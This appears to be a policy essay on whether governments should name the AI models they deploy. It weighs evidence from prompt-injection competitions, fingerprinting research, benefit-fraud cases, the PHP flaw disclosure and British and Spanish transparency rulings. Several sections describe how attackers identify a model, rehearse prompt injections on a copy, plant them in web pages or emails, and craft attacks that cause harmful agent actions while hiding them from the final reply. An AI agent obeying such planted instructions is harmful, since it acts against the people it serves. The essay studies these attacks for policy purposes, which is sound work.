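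Later work suggests that concealment is even harder. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that infers the software and hardware running a model from its replies alone, and reports that defending against it is difficult. Faking a model's identity may be easier than hiding it. *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* (2026) warns that an operator can spoof a fingerprint, so that customers who check which model they are paying for get the wrong answer. A government could in principle mislead attackers in the same way, but it would also mislead researchers and citizens trying to check its system.

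### What an attacker gains from the name

Pasquini and colleagues showed how an attacker can use a model's name to practise in private. They identified the model behind a simulated chat application that searched the web, developed a prompt injection on their own copy of the model, and planted it in a web page. The attack worked when the application retrieved the page. If a commercial model cannot be downloaded, an attacker could practise through the supplier's ordinary paid access. The experiment was a single case without a comparison group, so it does not show how much knowing the model's name helped the attack.

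Two large public competitions provide better numbers. The AI security company Gray Swan ran both with support from the UK AI Security Institute and several model developers. Contestants tried to make AI agents, meaning models that can use tools and take actions, break their rules. The organisers hid the models' names both times.

The first competition lasted about a month in spring 2025. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made 1.8 million attempts on 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts (about 3.4%) succeeded. Every model broke its rules at least once in every type of scenario. Hiding the models' names therefore did not prevent attacks from succeeding, but contestants could see each reply immediately and try again as often as they liked, unlike someone who submits a single benefit claim.

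Afterwards, the organisers ran a selection of successful attacks against other models to measure transfer, which is how well an attack developed on one model works on another. Attacks worked best on the model for which contestants had developed them, so knowing the model helps an attacker. But many also worked on other models, especially those from the same supplier. One reusable attack text succeeded in 45% to 58% of scenarios on three Google models and in 33% on models from Meta and Cohere.

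*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the later competition, in which 464 contestants made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. The contestants hid instructions in material that an agent would read, such as an email or a web page, much as a dishonest applicant might hide them in an uploaded document. An attack usually counted as a success only if it caused a harmful action and left no sign of it in the agent's final reply. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

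Dziemian and colleagues then repeated 2,679 of the successful attacks on all 13 models and two more. Even against the model it had already beaten, an attack did not always work a second time. For the Claude and GPT models, the repeat succeeded at least half the time. Results on other models depended heavily on where the attack came from:

| Where the attack first succeeded | Success when repeated on other models |
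|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model | 44% to 81% on every other model |
| Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models | 0% on Claude Opus 4.5, 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25% to 64% on more vulnerable models |

Suppose an agency runs Opus 4.5 and an attacker who doesn't know this practises on Qwen. His attack will almost certainly fail. If he knows the name, he can practise on Opus, and any attack he finds there has at least an even chance of working again. Knowing the name helps him a lot in this case, provided he can find such an attack. Contestants succeeded in only about one in 200 of their 12,000 attempts on Opus, and in 24 of 37 scenarios they never succeeded.

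If the agency runs Qwen, an attacker would gain little from knowing the model's name. About 53% of all the repeated attacks worked on Qwen, whichever model contestants had first used them on, so much of what he might try would work anyway. Secrecy therefore seems to add less protection to a model that is easy to attack than to one that is already hard to attack.

An attacker who cannot identify the model can instead practise on the most resistant model he can get. An attack that works on that model will probably work on others. This takes him longer, so secrecy still hinders him, but less than it would if attacks worked only on the model they were developed for.

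Attackers can also use the name to judge whether an agency is worth attacking. Attacks on the weakest model in the competition succeeded 17 times as often as attacks on the strongest, and the ranking is public. An agency with a weak model might therefore attract more attempts if it published the name. It could withhold the name, but it would gain more by changing the model. The exact version matters too. Of the repeated attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and only 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. If an agency named only the supplier, attackers wouldn't know which version it ran, but they would still know which model family's shared weaknesses to try.

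These figures probably overstate how well an arbitrary attack would transfer between models, because Dziemian and colleagues repeated only attacks that had already succeeded at least once. Contestants could also take an idea that had worked on one model and adapt it for another, which makes the models' weaknesses look more alike.

Neither competition compared attackers who knew the model's name with attackers who did not. An organiser could run that experiment fairly easily by telling a random half of the contestants which models they faced and limiting everyone to a few attempts. The difference between the two groups' results would directly measure how much knowing the name helps an attacker. Without such an experiment, the transfer results are the best available substitute.

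### Decoys and false information

Professional security testers have taken part in experiments on the related question of whether false information slows an attacker down. In the best known, the Tularosa study, 138 professional testers spent a full day trying to break into a test network, according to slides by Ferguson-Walter and colleagues. Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues (2021) analyse the study in *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception*.

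*Informing Autonomous Deception Systems with Cyber Expert Performance Data* (2021) describes the four conditions. One group of testers faced a network containing decoys, a second faced an ordinary network but was warned of possible deception, a third had both the decoys and the warning, and a control group had neither. Decoys and warnings both hindered the testers' progress towards the real targets. Testers who believed they were being deceived were also more likely to express confusion and self-doubt.

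Keeping the decoys secret also gave defenders more chances to notice an intruder. Testers who faced decoys without a warning set off significantly more of the decoys' alarms, according to thesis results quoted in *A Descriptive Model for Modelling Attacker Decision-Making in Cyber-Deception* (2025). In another controlled experiment, *The Moonraker Study* (2020), deception on the computers themselves prevented participants from completing a data theft task.

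Defenders of secrecy can fairly cite these results as evidence that uncertainty slows attackers. But the Tularosa study varied the decoys and the warnings, not whether testers knew what software the network ran. An agency that announces random manual checks but keeps secret which cases it will pick is a closer parallel than one that declines to name its model, since withholding a name does not plant a decoy. The Tularosa warnings suggest that announcing the checks could itself discourage attackers, and the agency could do so while also publishing the model's name.

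### From test networks to real agencies

Contestants in the later competition could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to trigger, advantages that a benefit fraudster would lack. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the contestants' success rates as an upper bound, but only for single-turn attacks. An attacker who can adapt over several exchanges, or who has help from an employee, might do better.

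The contestants' targets also differed from most of the government tools described so far because they were agents that could send messages, change files or approve requests, in settings such as online shopping, health care and software development. A successful attack on a tool that only summarises interviews would produce a misleading summary, but the officer reading it might notice the error. The competition results don't show how often this would happen.

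Newer competitions are moving closer to real products. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Reflection, describes repeated rounds of the same contest through August 2026 and a three-week bounty for attacks on agent software in production. Such tests can keep the success rates up to date as suppliers replace their models. They cannot show how many people would attack a welfare office, because contestants are motivated by prizes.

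These experiments also don't cover the simplest kind of cheating, in which an applicant hides no instructions and just uses the agency's model to refine a false story. The competitions measured whether agents followed planted instructions, not whether they accepted false claims, so it is unknown how much this applicant would gain from knowing which model the agency runs.

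## Field evidence on published rules and published software flaws

Contests cannot show how people behave when a real benefit or server is at stake. The best evidence comes from cases in which people learned the formula behind a benefits score, and from records of attacks on servers around the time a flaw became public.

### Colombia's poverty score

Colombia provides the strongest real-world case for secrecy. In the early 1990s its government began to direct social spending to the poor using a household census called Sisbén. Municipal officials went door to door asking about housing, utilities, education, income and family members. A computer program weighted the answers and gave each family a score from 0 (poorest) to 100. Urban families with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance.

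The central government wrote the questionnaire and the program, but each municipality processed its own interviews. Some time after July 1997, the national planning department explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation, which it also distributed as a pamphlet. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Camacho and Conover, 2010) examined the records of about 18 million city dwellers from 1994 to 2003. It found no reliable jump in the number of families at the eligibility line of 47 in the early years. From 1998, many more families scored just below the line than just above it, and the gap grew in later years.

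Camacho and Conover first had to rule out innocent explanations. The questionnaire allowed about 16 billion combinations of answers, and when they counted how many led to each score, they found no jump at 47. They also applied the formula to national household surveys from 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had nothing to gain from a low score, and again found no jump. This made the recession of 1999 an unlikely cause. They also found no signs that officials had moved on to poorer neighbourhoods.

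They then looked for traces of tampering. Recalculating the scores from the recorded answers mostly gave the recorded result, so the cheats had usually changed the answers and let the program calculate the score. About 415,000 people belonged to families whose answers were suspiciously similar to those of other families. Of these, 97% scored below 47, compared with half of the respondents in a 1993 national survey. One municipality recorded interviews with about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods on a single day, and all of them scored 31.

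The gap at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, but only among interviews from the six months before a vote, which suggests that politicians were buying support. By a rough calculation, about three million people had their scores changed, at a cost of about 7% of the health and social security budget.

This is good evidence that releasing a formula can lead to costly cheating, although residents were learning around the same time that they needed a low score and not just an interview, which may explain part of the change. It is weaker evidence for keeping a formula from the public, because the planning department had given it to the officials who ran the census, and Camacho and Conover attribute much of the cheating to people involved in running it. Hiding the formula from applicants would not have stopped anyone who already had the pamphlet. Outside scrutiny may have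 helped a little, since the gap was somewhat smaller in municipalities with more community organisations and higher newspaper circulation. Camacho and Conover also needed the formula to recalculate the scores.

The government started a second census in 2003 with new questions and a secret formula. Camacho and Conover thought these changes would help, but they also cite a 2008 study that documents manipulation by individuals in the second census. People can often guess what a question is for. Adding a question about flat-screen televisions to a census led people to underreport owning one by 16% in a follow-up survey, according to another study, which Björkegren and his co-authors cite in the paper discussed next.

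### A phone experiment in Kenya

The Colombian records show what happened after a release but include no comparison group that never received the formula. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, ran an experiment that varied how much people knew. Their smartphone app recorded how 1,557 people in Kenya used their phones and paid them based on that use. It imitated lending apps that infer from phone use whether a customer will repay.

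The researchers first paid randomly chosen participants to change particular habits, such as making more calls or receiving fewer texts, to find out how hard each habit was to change. Participants could change outgoing messages more easily than incoming ones, and texts more easily than calls. Participants also found it harder to change how much their call lengths varied than to change the average.

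In the main test, the researchers told participants that they could earn up to 1,000 Kenyan shillings if the app guessed that they belonged to a certain type, such as high earners or intelligent people. Some participants also learned details of the formula behind the guess. This disclosure reduced predictive performance by 23% on average with an ordinary formula, and by about 8% with one designed to withstand manipulation. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that moving from a secret rule to an open one would have reduced predictive performance by less than 8% in this setting.

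A simplified version of their model, with a single habit, shows how the better formula works. Suppose a rule pays β shillings for each extra text message, and the money and trouble of sending *a* extra messages are equivalent to *ca*²/2 shillings, where *c* measures how hard the habit is for a person to change. The person gains βa − *ca*²/2, which is largest when *a* = β/*c*. If β is 10, someone with *c* = 2 sends five extra messages and someone with *c* = 10 sends one. If everybody had the same *c*, all the counts would rise equally and the agency could subtract the increase. The damage comes from differences in *c*, which let people who find the habit easier to change overtake those who find it harder. The better formula predicts these reactions, which the standard method ignores, and relies more on habits that are hard to fake.

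These percentages come from a game that researchers invited people to play, with no penalty for pretending. Possible prosecution should make gaming rarer among real benefit claimants, but a pension is worth far more than 1,000 shillings, which gives them more reason to lie. The experiment still shows that an agency can recover much of the loss from openness by choosing better criteria. An agency should at least try this before deciding to keep its criteria secret.

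### What a model's name leaves out

Both the Colombian officials and the Kenyan participants exploited the weights that determine how much each answer or habit counts. The Colombian officials also knew the threshold. The name of a general-purpose model reveals neither. If a ministry discloses that it summarises claims with GPT-5.2, an applicant does not learn which answer would move her family's score from 48 to 47.

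When Björkegren and colleagues describe the information disclosed in Kenya as "the model used to predict the outcome", they mean the formula, not the name of a product. The 23% figure therefore does not measure the loss from naming a supplier and version. Likewise, the fraud argument that Britain's welfare department makes against disclosure is much stronger for its criteria than for the names of its models.

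Disclosing a product's name could reveal an agency's rule if the product contained that rule. For example, a supplier might sell the same fixed scoring formula to many agencies and describe its factors in sales material. The agency would then have reason to treat the product's name as part of the rule. Naming a language model that grades applications would partly reveal the rule, because an applicant can try out drafts on her own copy of the model but still has to guess the agency's instructions.

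A gamed rule is also harder to repair than a software flaw. A programmer can usually fix a flaw without changing what the software is for, and attackers can no longer use the published flaw against anyone who has installed the fix. An agency cannot repair a poverty threshold this way, because moving the line or changing the weights changes which families get health insurance.

### Attacks after a flaw becomes public

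The disclosure of software flaws is a closer parallel to naming a model, since both attackers and defenders can act on the information. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, the study by Sabyasachi Mitra and Sam Ransbotham mentioned earlier, compared flaws whose finders published everything with flaws whose finders limited the disclosure. Besides speeding up attacks, full publication spread roughly the same number of them across a larger share of potential targets. This effect was stronger when many flaws became public at once. Mitra and Ransbotham suggest that attackers may choose such periods because security staff are busy.

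This supports delaying publication of a flaw's details, at least until a repair is ready. It does not directly support concealing which software an organisation runs, because the study compared ways of publishing flaws, not organisations that did and did not name their software.

### The PHP emergency of October 2026

A recent case shows that one of the two kinds of secrecy can exist without the other. PHP is a programming language that runs on about 70% of websites. According to Whittaker's *PHP had a rough week for security* (2026), researchers found several bugs in PHP in 2024, but developers left them unfixed because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team, with help from AI, built working attacks. The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) explains one of the two flaws involved. If a request used up its permitted memory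 at a particular moment, PHP could leave half-prepared data behind and later treat it as valid. An attacker could use this to run their own code on the server without logging in.

The people who found the flaws told the foundation privately, and for months it worked with the largest web hosts so they could install the fixes before the public announcement. Then the flaws' catalogue numbers leaked. EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026) reports that the project responded by releasing the fixes earlier than planned. The project published them on 21 October.

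Some attackers tried the attack before the release. Amazon runs decoy servers to observe attacks, and *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon's finding that someone had tried the attack on a decoy on 17 October. Amazon could not tell how the attacker knew about the flaws. Several more groups seem to have tried in the twelve hours before the release. Government agencies across Europe took websites offline as a precaution, according to Censys' *PHP2Shell*. Within days of the release, an attacker ran code on a researcher's decoy, which was using the last version of PHP before the repair.

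No wave of mass break-ins had followed by 30 October. Whittaker credits the secrecy of the preparations, which had largely held, and luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. According to an explanation Tsai links to, the attack depends on reaching the same slot on a server twice, which is difficult when other visitors keep changing the order. In December, Irei (2026) was still asking in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted.

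Later findings were more serious for governments. *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* (Greig, 2026) describes a campaign that the security company Dream attributed to a Chinese group. The attackers used a search engine for internet-connected devices to find about 19,000 firewalls of a type that ran PHP. They narrowed the list to 240 by country and version, and broke into 24. Two of these appeared to belong to an organisation affiliated with the US government, and the attackers concentrated on them. Most of the attacks took place on 23 and 24 October, after the PHP project had released its fix. In a separate case, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempts Continue Amid Suspected N. Korea Global Scanning Activity* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that attackers obtained password data and login secrets from a European government body. *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire,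 2026) reports that seven more critical fixes followed in November, one of them because an October fix had been incomplete.

The months of secrecy protected the details of the flaws temporarily, while a repair was under way. Nobody tried to hide which organisations used PHP, and the attackers in Dream's account found them without a public register. But they did need to know the version, because they had tailored the attack to it. A defender of secrecy could point out that no search engine can find an AI tool inside a ministry, and that a register naming the tool's model would give attackers some of the information that a search engine could not.

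InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) reports that operators spent the day of the release working out whether they ran PHP at all, where to get the fix and how to check that it was installed. An agency that buys a finished product from a contractor may know just as little about the model inside it.

### When a named model proves faulty

If an agency has named its model and someone publishes a flaw in that model, attackers learn at once that the agency is exposed. So do the agency's staff, its contractors and anyone who might warn it. Whether this helps the attackers or the agency more depends largely on how quickly the agency can act.

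Suppose attackers need ten days to find an agency that has not named its model, and no time to find one that has. An agency with good records learns on day 1 that it is affected, whether or not it has named the model. An agency with poor records takes until day 15 if it has stayed silent, but if it has named the model, an outsider warns it on day 1. The repair then takes either 2 days or 60. The number of days on which attackers can exploit the flaw is as follows (all the inputs are invented):

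| Agency | Days at risk if silent | Days at risk if named |
|---|---|---|
| Good records, fast repair | 0 | 3 |
| Good records, slow repair | 51 | 61 |
| Poor records, fast repair | 7 | 3 |
| Poor records, slow repair | 65 | 61 |

Publishing the model's name gains attackers at most three days when repair is fast and the full ten when it is slow. The agency with poor records saves four days in both cases. If half of all agencies keep poor records, naming models therefore reduces total exposure when repairs are fast and increases it when they are slow. An attacker can identify a public chatbot's model in a few messages, so the agency with good records loses almost nothing by publishing the name.

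An agency should certainly keep good private records, and the best defense of secrecy is that these could provide the early warning without telling attackers anything. But an internal list is useful only if someone maintains it, and outsiders cannot notice missing or outdated entries. They also cannot warn an agency about a model they don't know it uses. Swire noted this difficulty for any product with many scattered users.

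AI models can fall at either end of this range. When an agency rents a model over the internet, the supplier can add a filter or replace the model for all its customers at once, so the agency's own speed matters little. An agency that runs its own copy, or insists on a fixed version so that its test results stay valid, may need weeks to test a replacement. Some weaknesses, such as prompt injection, have no complete repair. While such a weakness lasts, an attacker can keep using the model's name, and the agency's quickest defence is to restrict what the tool may do or switch it off.

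Some faults, such as mistranslation, harm claimants without any attacker. Slow repair of these faults strengthens rather than weakens the case for publishing the model's name, because each further week adds decisions that someone may need to reopen.

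## Freedom-of-information rulings on government AI

In a freedom-of-information dispute, a public body must say what harm it fears from releasing particular records, and on appeal it can try to prove that harm. Two British cases and a Spanish one show how far governments have managed to do so for their algorithms. Nobody in these cases asked for the exact version of a model, so they are only indirect evidence about disclosing model names.

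### What a British public body has to show

In Britain, someone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner, the regulator for data protection and public records. The next step is an appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, where a judge and two other members consider the case from the beginning.

The First-tier Tribunal's *Thomas Elsbury v The Information Commissioner* (2025) sets out the prejudice test in three steps. The public body must name a protected interest that disclosure could harm, such as tax collection. It must show that the harm would be real and that disclosure would cause it. The tribunal then considers whether the harm would occur or would only be likely to occur. Even a body that meets the test must release the information unless the public interest in secrecy outweighs the public interest in disclosure.

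The causal link is the hard part to prove. In the formula given earlier, the body has to show that attackers would succeed more often with the information (p1) than without it (p0). Evidence that fraud is common or expensive does not establish this by itself, because it concerns the number of attempts and the loss from each.

The First-tier Tribunal's *Jake Hurfurt v Information Commissioner & Anor* (2026) explains that under British freedom-of-information law, disclosing a record to a requester counts as disclosing it to the world, and the public body cannot attach conditions. The tribunal must therefore consider what a fraudster could do with the record, even when a researcher requested it. It must also weigh the public interest as it stood when the body should have answered the request, however long the appeal takes.

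### The tax authority and its language models

The tax adviser Thomas Elsbury runs a business that specialises in tax relief for research and development. Applicants and their advisers had shown him letters from HM Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, that contained American spellings, em dashes and statements that did not fit the facts. He suspected that officials were using AI to write them, perhaps without permission.

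In December 2023 he asked HMRC how the team that checks these claims used large language models. He asked what the models were for, how HMRC had chosen them, who provided them and how it protected taxpayers' data. He also requested any studies of accuracy, the rules on human oversight and plans for further use. Naming the providers would have disclosed one part of the models' identity, but he did not ask about versions.

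HMRC replied in January 2024 that it held the information but would not release it, because doing so could harm tax collection. It repeated this in May after an internal review. In September, during the Commissioner's investigation, HMRC said that its answer had been wrong and that it should have neither confirmed nor denied holding the information. The Commissioner accepted this. He reasoned that not knowing what HMRC held would make fraudsters less confident of success and so deter them.

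The First-tier Tribunal overturned his decision in August 2025. It found that HMRC had argued for a causal link and a likelihood of harm but had given no evidence for either, and it called the risk of extra fraud "unsubstantiated and unevidenced". It also considered the change of position untenable because HMRC had already confirmed twice that it held the information.

HMRC maintained that the public already had enough information for a debate, while the Commissioner had found nothing in public that undermined the refusal to confirm or deny whether the team used AI. The tribunal concluded that HMRC could not rely on both points, because if public information did not reveal whether the team used AI, the public did not have enough information to debate it.

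Elsbury described harm from secrecy. He said that HMRC now challenged about 20% of claims, up from 2–5%, and that he knew of small businesses that had chosen to repay relief worth £5,000 to £10,000 with interest rather than answer letters that seemed to come from an AI. Annual claims had fallen from 80,000–90,000 to 66,000, and the tribunal thought it plausible that discouraged applicants explained as much of the fall as deterred fraudsters did. This is weak evidence too, because more frequent challenges could put people off claiming whether or not an AI wrote the letters.

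The case is also limited in what it can show because nobody argued against Elsbury at the hearing. HMRC was not a party, and the Commissioner neither attended nor sent a lawyer. But HMRC had the chance to offer examples in its first reply, in the internal review and during the Commissioner's investigation, and the tribunal also read HMRC's confidential submissions.

The tribunal ordered HMRC to state, within 35 working days or after any further appeal, whether it had held the information sought in each part of the request. If it had, HMRC could either supply the information or refuse again and give its grounds. The tribunal did not order HMRC to name a model or a provider, although some press reports suggested that HMRC now had to reveal its AI. A fraudster would learn less from confirmation that a team uses language models than from the supplier's name, so HMRC could still try to show that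 disclosing the name would be dangerous.

### The welfare department's fraud assessments

The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays British benefits, put up a much stronger defence. In April 2022 Jake Hurfurt requested its data protection impact assessments for any use of profiling, machine learning or AI in its fraud intelligence service. Of the five assessments that fell within the request, one described data stores and tools for countering fraud, and another covered the Universal Advances Fraud Risk Model. The department's tools flag suspicious-looking transactions, which a member of staff then examines.

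In May 2022, the department refused to release anything. It released redacted versions the following February, after one of the Commissioner's staff visited to discuss what the department could black out. Hurfurt accepted that details of cyber security should stay secret but argued that the redactions went too far. The tribunal heard the case in May 2024 and decided it in March 2026. The judge apologised for the delay, citing illness and other duties.

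The First-tier Tribunal sorted the remaining redactions into five groups and allowed the department to withhold all of them:

| Information withheld | How criminals might use it, according to the tribunal |
|---|---|
| Technical measures | To understand and avoid the department's cyber security |
| Names of staff and teams, and what the teams do | To target individuals, make phishing messages convincing or avoid a team's checks |
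| Explanations of projects, including their subjects and dates | To avoid benefits under scrutiny and move to others |
| Risk assessments | Mostly explained in a confidential part of the decision |
| How and how often the department shares data | To aim their efforts better |

Much of this reasoning relied on the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that are harmless separately can become harmful when combined. Some team names were already public, and a criminal who also knew what a team was working on could write a believable message to a claimant. The date of an assessment, combined with a project's subject, might indicate how far the project had got and what software and hardware it used.

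The tribunal refused to limit the mosaic effect to widely publicised information or to what a law-abiding reader would piece together, because a criminal may already hold documents obtained by deception. This is realistic, but it makes the mosaic argument very hard to rebut, since a requester cannot show which pieces criminals lack. The department also argued that releasing these assessments would encourage requests for others. Here the tribunal set one limit, saying that officials should judge each later request in light of what is public when it arrives. That would have been difficult for the department, which kept no register of what it had already released under freedom-of-information law.

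To show the danger, the department's former head of advanced analytics, Mr Boundy, described two large benefit frauds. In one, seven people made claims with stolen identities. In the other, five people used fake documents to make false claims totalling £53.9 million between 2016 and 2021. They resubmitted rejected claims until somebody approved them. The tribunal noted that there was no sign in either case that the fraudsters had used the department's data or knew how it processed data. The second fraud is a good example of Swire's repeated attack. The gang could keep trying without learning why a claim had failed, so better detection of repeated claims would probably have hindered them more than secrecy about the checks.

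Boundy also made the claim closest to the dispute over model names, that naming specific software and services could let attackers exploit known vulnerabilities in them. The attacks on PHP and the results of the AI attack competitions lend this some support. However, his work did not involve security or intelligence, and he knew few specific examples of criminals exploiting information about the department's systems. Hurfurt had already conceded the cyber security material, so nobody needed to test the claim further. In its published reasons, the tribunal did not separately decide whether naming a product causes harm.

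Another witness, Christine Caine, also had difficulty when the panel asked for cases in which criminals had exploited information obtained from the department. She described criminals exchanging information for use in fraud, but did not know whether it included anything about the department's systems that was not already public, because a different team dealt with that.

During the first day's private session, the Commissioner's lawyer questioned Boundy about the redacted lists of risks, and Boundy agreed that risks to the department's systems were different from risks to claimants' rights. The next morning, the department's lawyer said it had reconsidered and would release information on data protection risks wherever this was not mixed with security risks. Hurfurt received the risk scores from all five assessments and more text from three of them. By the end, the department had released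 most of the assessment that covered the Universal Advances model.

The department had withheld these scores for two years because it said they would help criminals, and the Commissioner had agreed. The department dropped the objection after a few questions from a lawyer who had read the documents. This suggests that at least some of its original fears came from habit, or from redacting whole passages without considering each part.

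The tribunal still allowed the department to withhold the remaining information. It did not give the department's own opinion significant weight, but it read the documents and drew what it called a common-sense inference that criminals change their behaviour when they know where the authorities are looking. The sums at stake were also large, as the department had lost an estimated £8.3 billion to fraud and error in 2022–23, about three quarters of it to fraud. The tribunal worried even more about the personal data of over 20 million people. A person whose data is stolen may bear the loss alone, while taxpayers share the cost of a false claim.

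The tribunal found little public benefit in releasing the remaining redacted material, because most of it did not concern AI, bias or automated decisions. It also pointed out that the Commissioner and the National Audit Office oversee the department's use of data.

The tribunal nevertheless criticised the documents. It thought much of their content did not belong in data protection assessments, and that they failed to separate risks to claimants from risks to systems. The department's published privacy charter was also inadequate, which strengthened the case for disclosure. But the poor drafting helped the department, because the tribunal decided that separating the material would leave only meaningless fragments. An agency that kept its security notes in a separate document could not use that argument to withhold a page describing a tool's model, purpose and risks to claimants.

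### Spain's electricity subsidy

The Spanish case concerned a request for source code, which reveals far more than a product's name. The code was for BOSCO, a government program that decides who qualifies for a discount on electricity. The electricity company enters an applicant's details, and the program returns a green or red flag, which the company has to follow. Applicants who are refused usually get no reasons. BOSCO is a conventional program that translates legal rules into code, not a language model.

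In September 2018, Civio, a Spanish foundation that monitors public institutions, requested the program's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents explaining how it worked. The ministry did not answer. When Civio complained to Spain's transparency council, the ministry cited national and public security, personal data and intellectual property. In February 2019 the council dismissed the security claims because the ministry had barely argued them. It ordered the release of everything except the code, which it considered intellectual property. The ministry then handed over a functional analysis, which describes what the program is meant to do, and a set of test cases.

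Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* reports that in 2019 the organization found significant errors that kept eligible people from receiving the subsidy. Civio later told the courts that the program had turned down widows and had asked large families for a form of consent that the law did not require. It wanted the code so that it could check for other errors.

Nobody has established how many people these errors affected. According to Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019), only 1.1 million of 5.5 million potential beneficiaries were receiving the discount. Civio attributed the low uptake to the software, a complex application process and the lack of information about refusals. AlgorithmWatch's *Spain* counts half a million people who had been turned down although they might be eligible, but it does not show that the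 program was at fault in each case.

A court in Madrid rejected Civio's claim to the code in December 2021, and the National Court did the same in April 2024. Both relied on a report by the senior official whose unit ran the system. He warned that attackers could study the code for "zero-day" flaws, meaning flaws not yet known to those responsible for the software. The ministry's staff would have no defence ready and might not notice the intrusion. Attackers could then read or alter applicants' data, including whether someone had a disability or was a victim of gender violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) reports that the court also accepted the dangers of attackers mining cryptocurrency and reaching the tax agency's data.

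The courts also thought disclosing the code was unnecessary, because the functional analysis and test cases already showed how the program worked and an applicant could always challenge the decision itself. As a fallback, Civio had asked for only the part of the code that decides eligibility, but the first court refused because Civio had made this request too late in the proceedings.

Spain's Supreme Court reversed these rulings on 11 September 2025. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), the court could not reopen the lower courts' findings of fact, so it accepted that disclosing the code would create some risk. But Spanish law required the lower courts to weigh that risk against the public interest in access, and they had refused access without doing so.

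The court's main argument addressed a second expert report, from the National Cryptologic Centre, a government security body. The centre had stated that revealing source code makes the vulnerabilities of *any* application more severe. The court replied that a risk common to all programs could not by itself justify refusal, because then nobody could ever obtain a government's source code. The law treats security as a ground for refusal to be weighed in each case, and accepting the centre's general statement would have made that ground absolute.

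In BOSCO's case, the court found that the government had not described the risks of disclosure precisely enough and that the program had a narrow function. The code contained no applicants' data, and the government had published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, despite the same general risk. The court also accepted the computer-security argument that outside reviewers can find flaws early, and added that officials who expect scrutiny have a reason to build more carefully.

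The court weighed these risks against the importance of the subsidy to poor households and the way the program worked. Decisions were automatic and came without reasons, so one error could affect many applicants, who would struggle to notice or contest it. No independent authority was checking such programs at the time. The court therefore disagreed that the functional analysis was sufficient. Only the code would let an outsider verify in detail that the program followed the law.

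The court agreed with the government that copyright protected BOSCO. But copyright exists largely to reward creators and let them recover their investment, which matters less when a government writes a program to carry out its own duties. The court suggested that the government could deal with the risk of unauthorised copying by forbidding Civio to share or reuse the code, or by requiring it to sign a confidentiality agreement.

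That reasoning would be less persuasive for code or model weights belonging to a commercial supplier, which does have an investment to recover. It has little bearing on a model's name, because naming a product does not give anyone a copy of it.

Spain's court could consider a confidentiality agreement, which is closer to a closed audit. The British tribunal could not have offered Hurfurt the assessments on condition that he kept them to himself. It could only release them to everyone or to no one, so it was bound to give more weight to the risk from the reader most likely to misuse them.

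The judgment grants Civio access to the source code but does not require the government to publish anything, although Civio (2025) announced it as an order to release the code. Civio's *Management Report 2025* records that the ministry had not delivered the code by the end of 2025, and lists enforcement of the judgment among its aims for 2026. *Hidden automated decisions for social services* (Vink, 2026) describes a €25,000 grant that will help Civio file new requests citing the judgment and document how agencies resist them. Civio has put the functional analysis and test cases online, but the ministry had already provided those in response to the council's 2019 decision.

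### Proof of fraud and proof of harm from disclosure

The governments in all three cases had something worth protecting, and the two British bodies clearly faced determined fraudsters. But all three found it harder to show that releasing the records would help fraud or attacks succeed.

| Case | What the requester wanted | Public evidence that disclosure would cause harm |
|---|---|---|
| HMRC | Uses, providers and safeguards of any language models | None |
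| DWP | Five assessments describing fraud controls | Officials' opinions and an inference about how criminals behave |
| BOSCO | Source code | Two expert reports, one of them about software in general |

The inference in the DWP case was reasonable for much of what the department withheld, such as which benefits were under special scrutiny. Citing Hurfurt's case as authority for hiding a model's name would apply the tribunal's reasoning to a different kind of information. The tribunal also stressed that its decision set no precedent for later requests.

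Under the Spanish court's approach in BOSCO, a ministry that withheld a model's name on security grounds would have to explain why naming that model would put that particular system at risk. A general claim that naming software helps attackers would not be enough, since this is true of all software to some degree. But the ruling does not establish that governments must name their models. The court ordered the release of source code, which gives an attacker much more to work with than a name does, but its decision depended on the code's value to Civio, which could use it to check whether the system followed the law. A name would have been much less useful to Civio.

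Defenders of secrecy can fairly reply that the lack of examples proves little. If agencies rarely release such records, criminals have few chances to misuse them, and an agency that had been attacked might prefer not to describe it in court. The lack of examples is stronger evidence in the DWP case, where the department's witnesses could give evidence in private and the panel asked them directly.

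### Evidence heard in private

Readers of the two British decisions cannot fully judge the evidence because part of it is confidential. In Hurfurt's case, the First-tier Tribunal repeatedly refers to a closed decision, including for its reasons on staff names, risk assessments, data sharing and the public interest. The department's lawyer relied on intelligence described only in the closed evidence. That evidence may include a real case of criminals exploiting inside information, but the published summary gives none, and both witnesses said that other teams would know more.

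Hurfurt had to argue about passages he could not read. He received a summary of the private session and could suggest questions, which the panel and the Commissioner's lawyer then confirmed they had covered. The arrangement partly worked, because the private questioning led to the extra disclosures. But the Commissioner's office had also inspected the documents privately during the earlier investigation, and had approved redactions that the department later abandoned. Private inspection can evidently miss a lot unless someone in the room has the job of challenging each claim.

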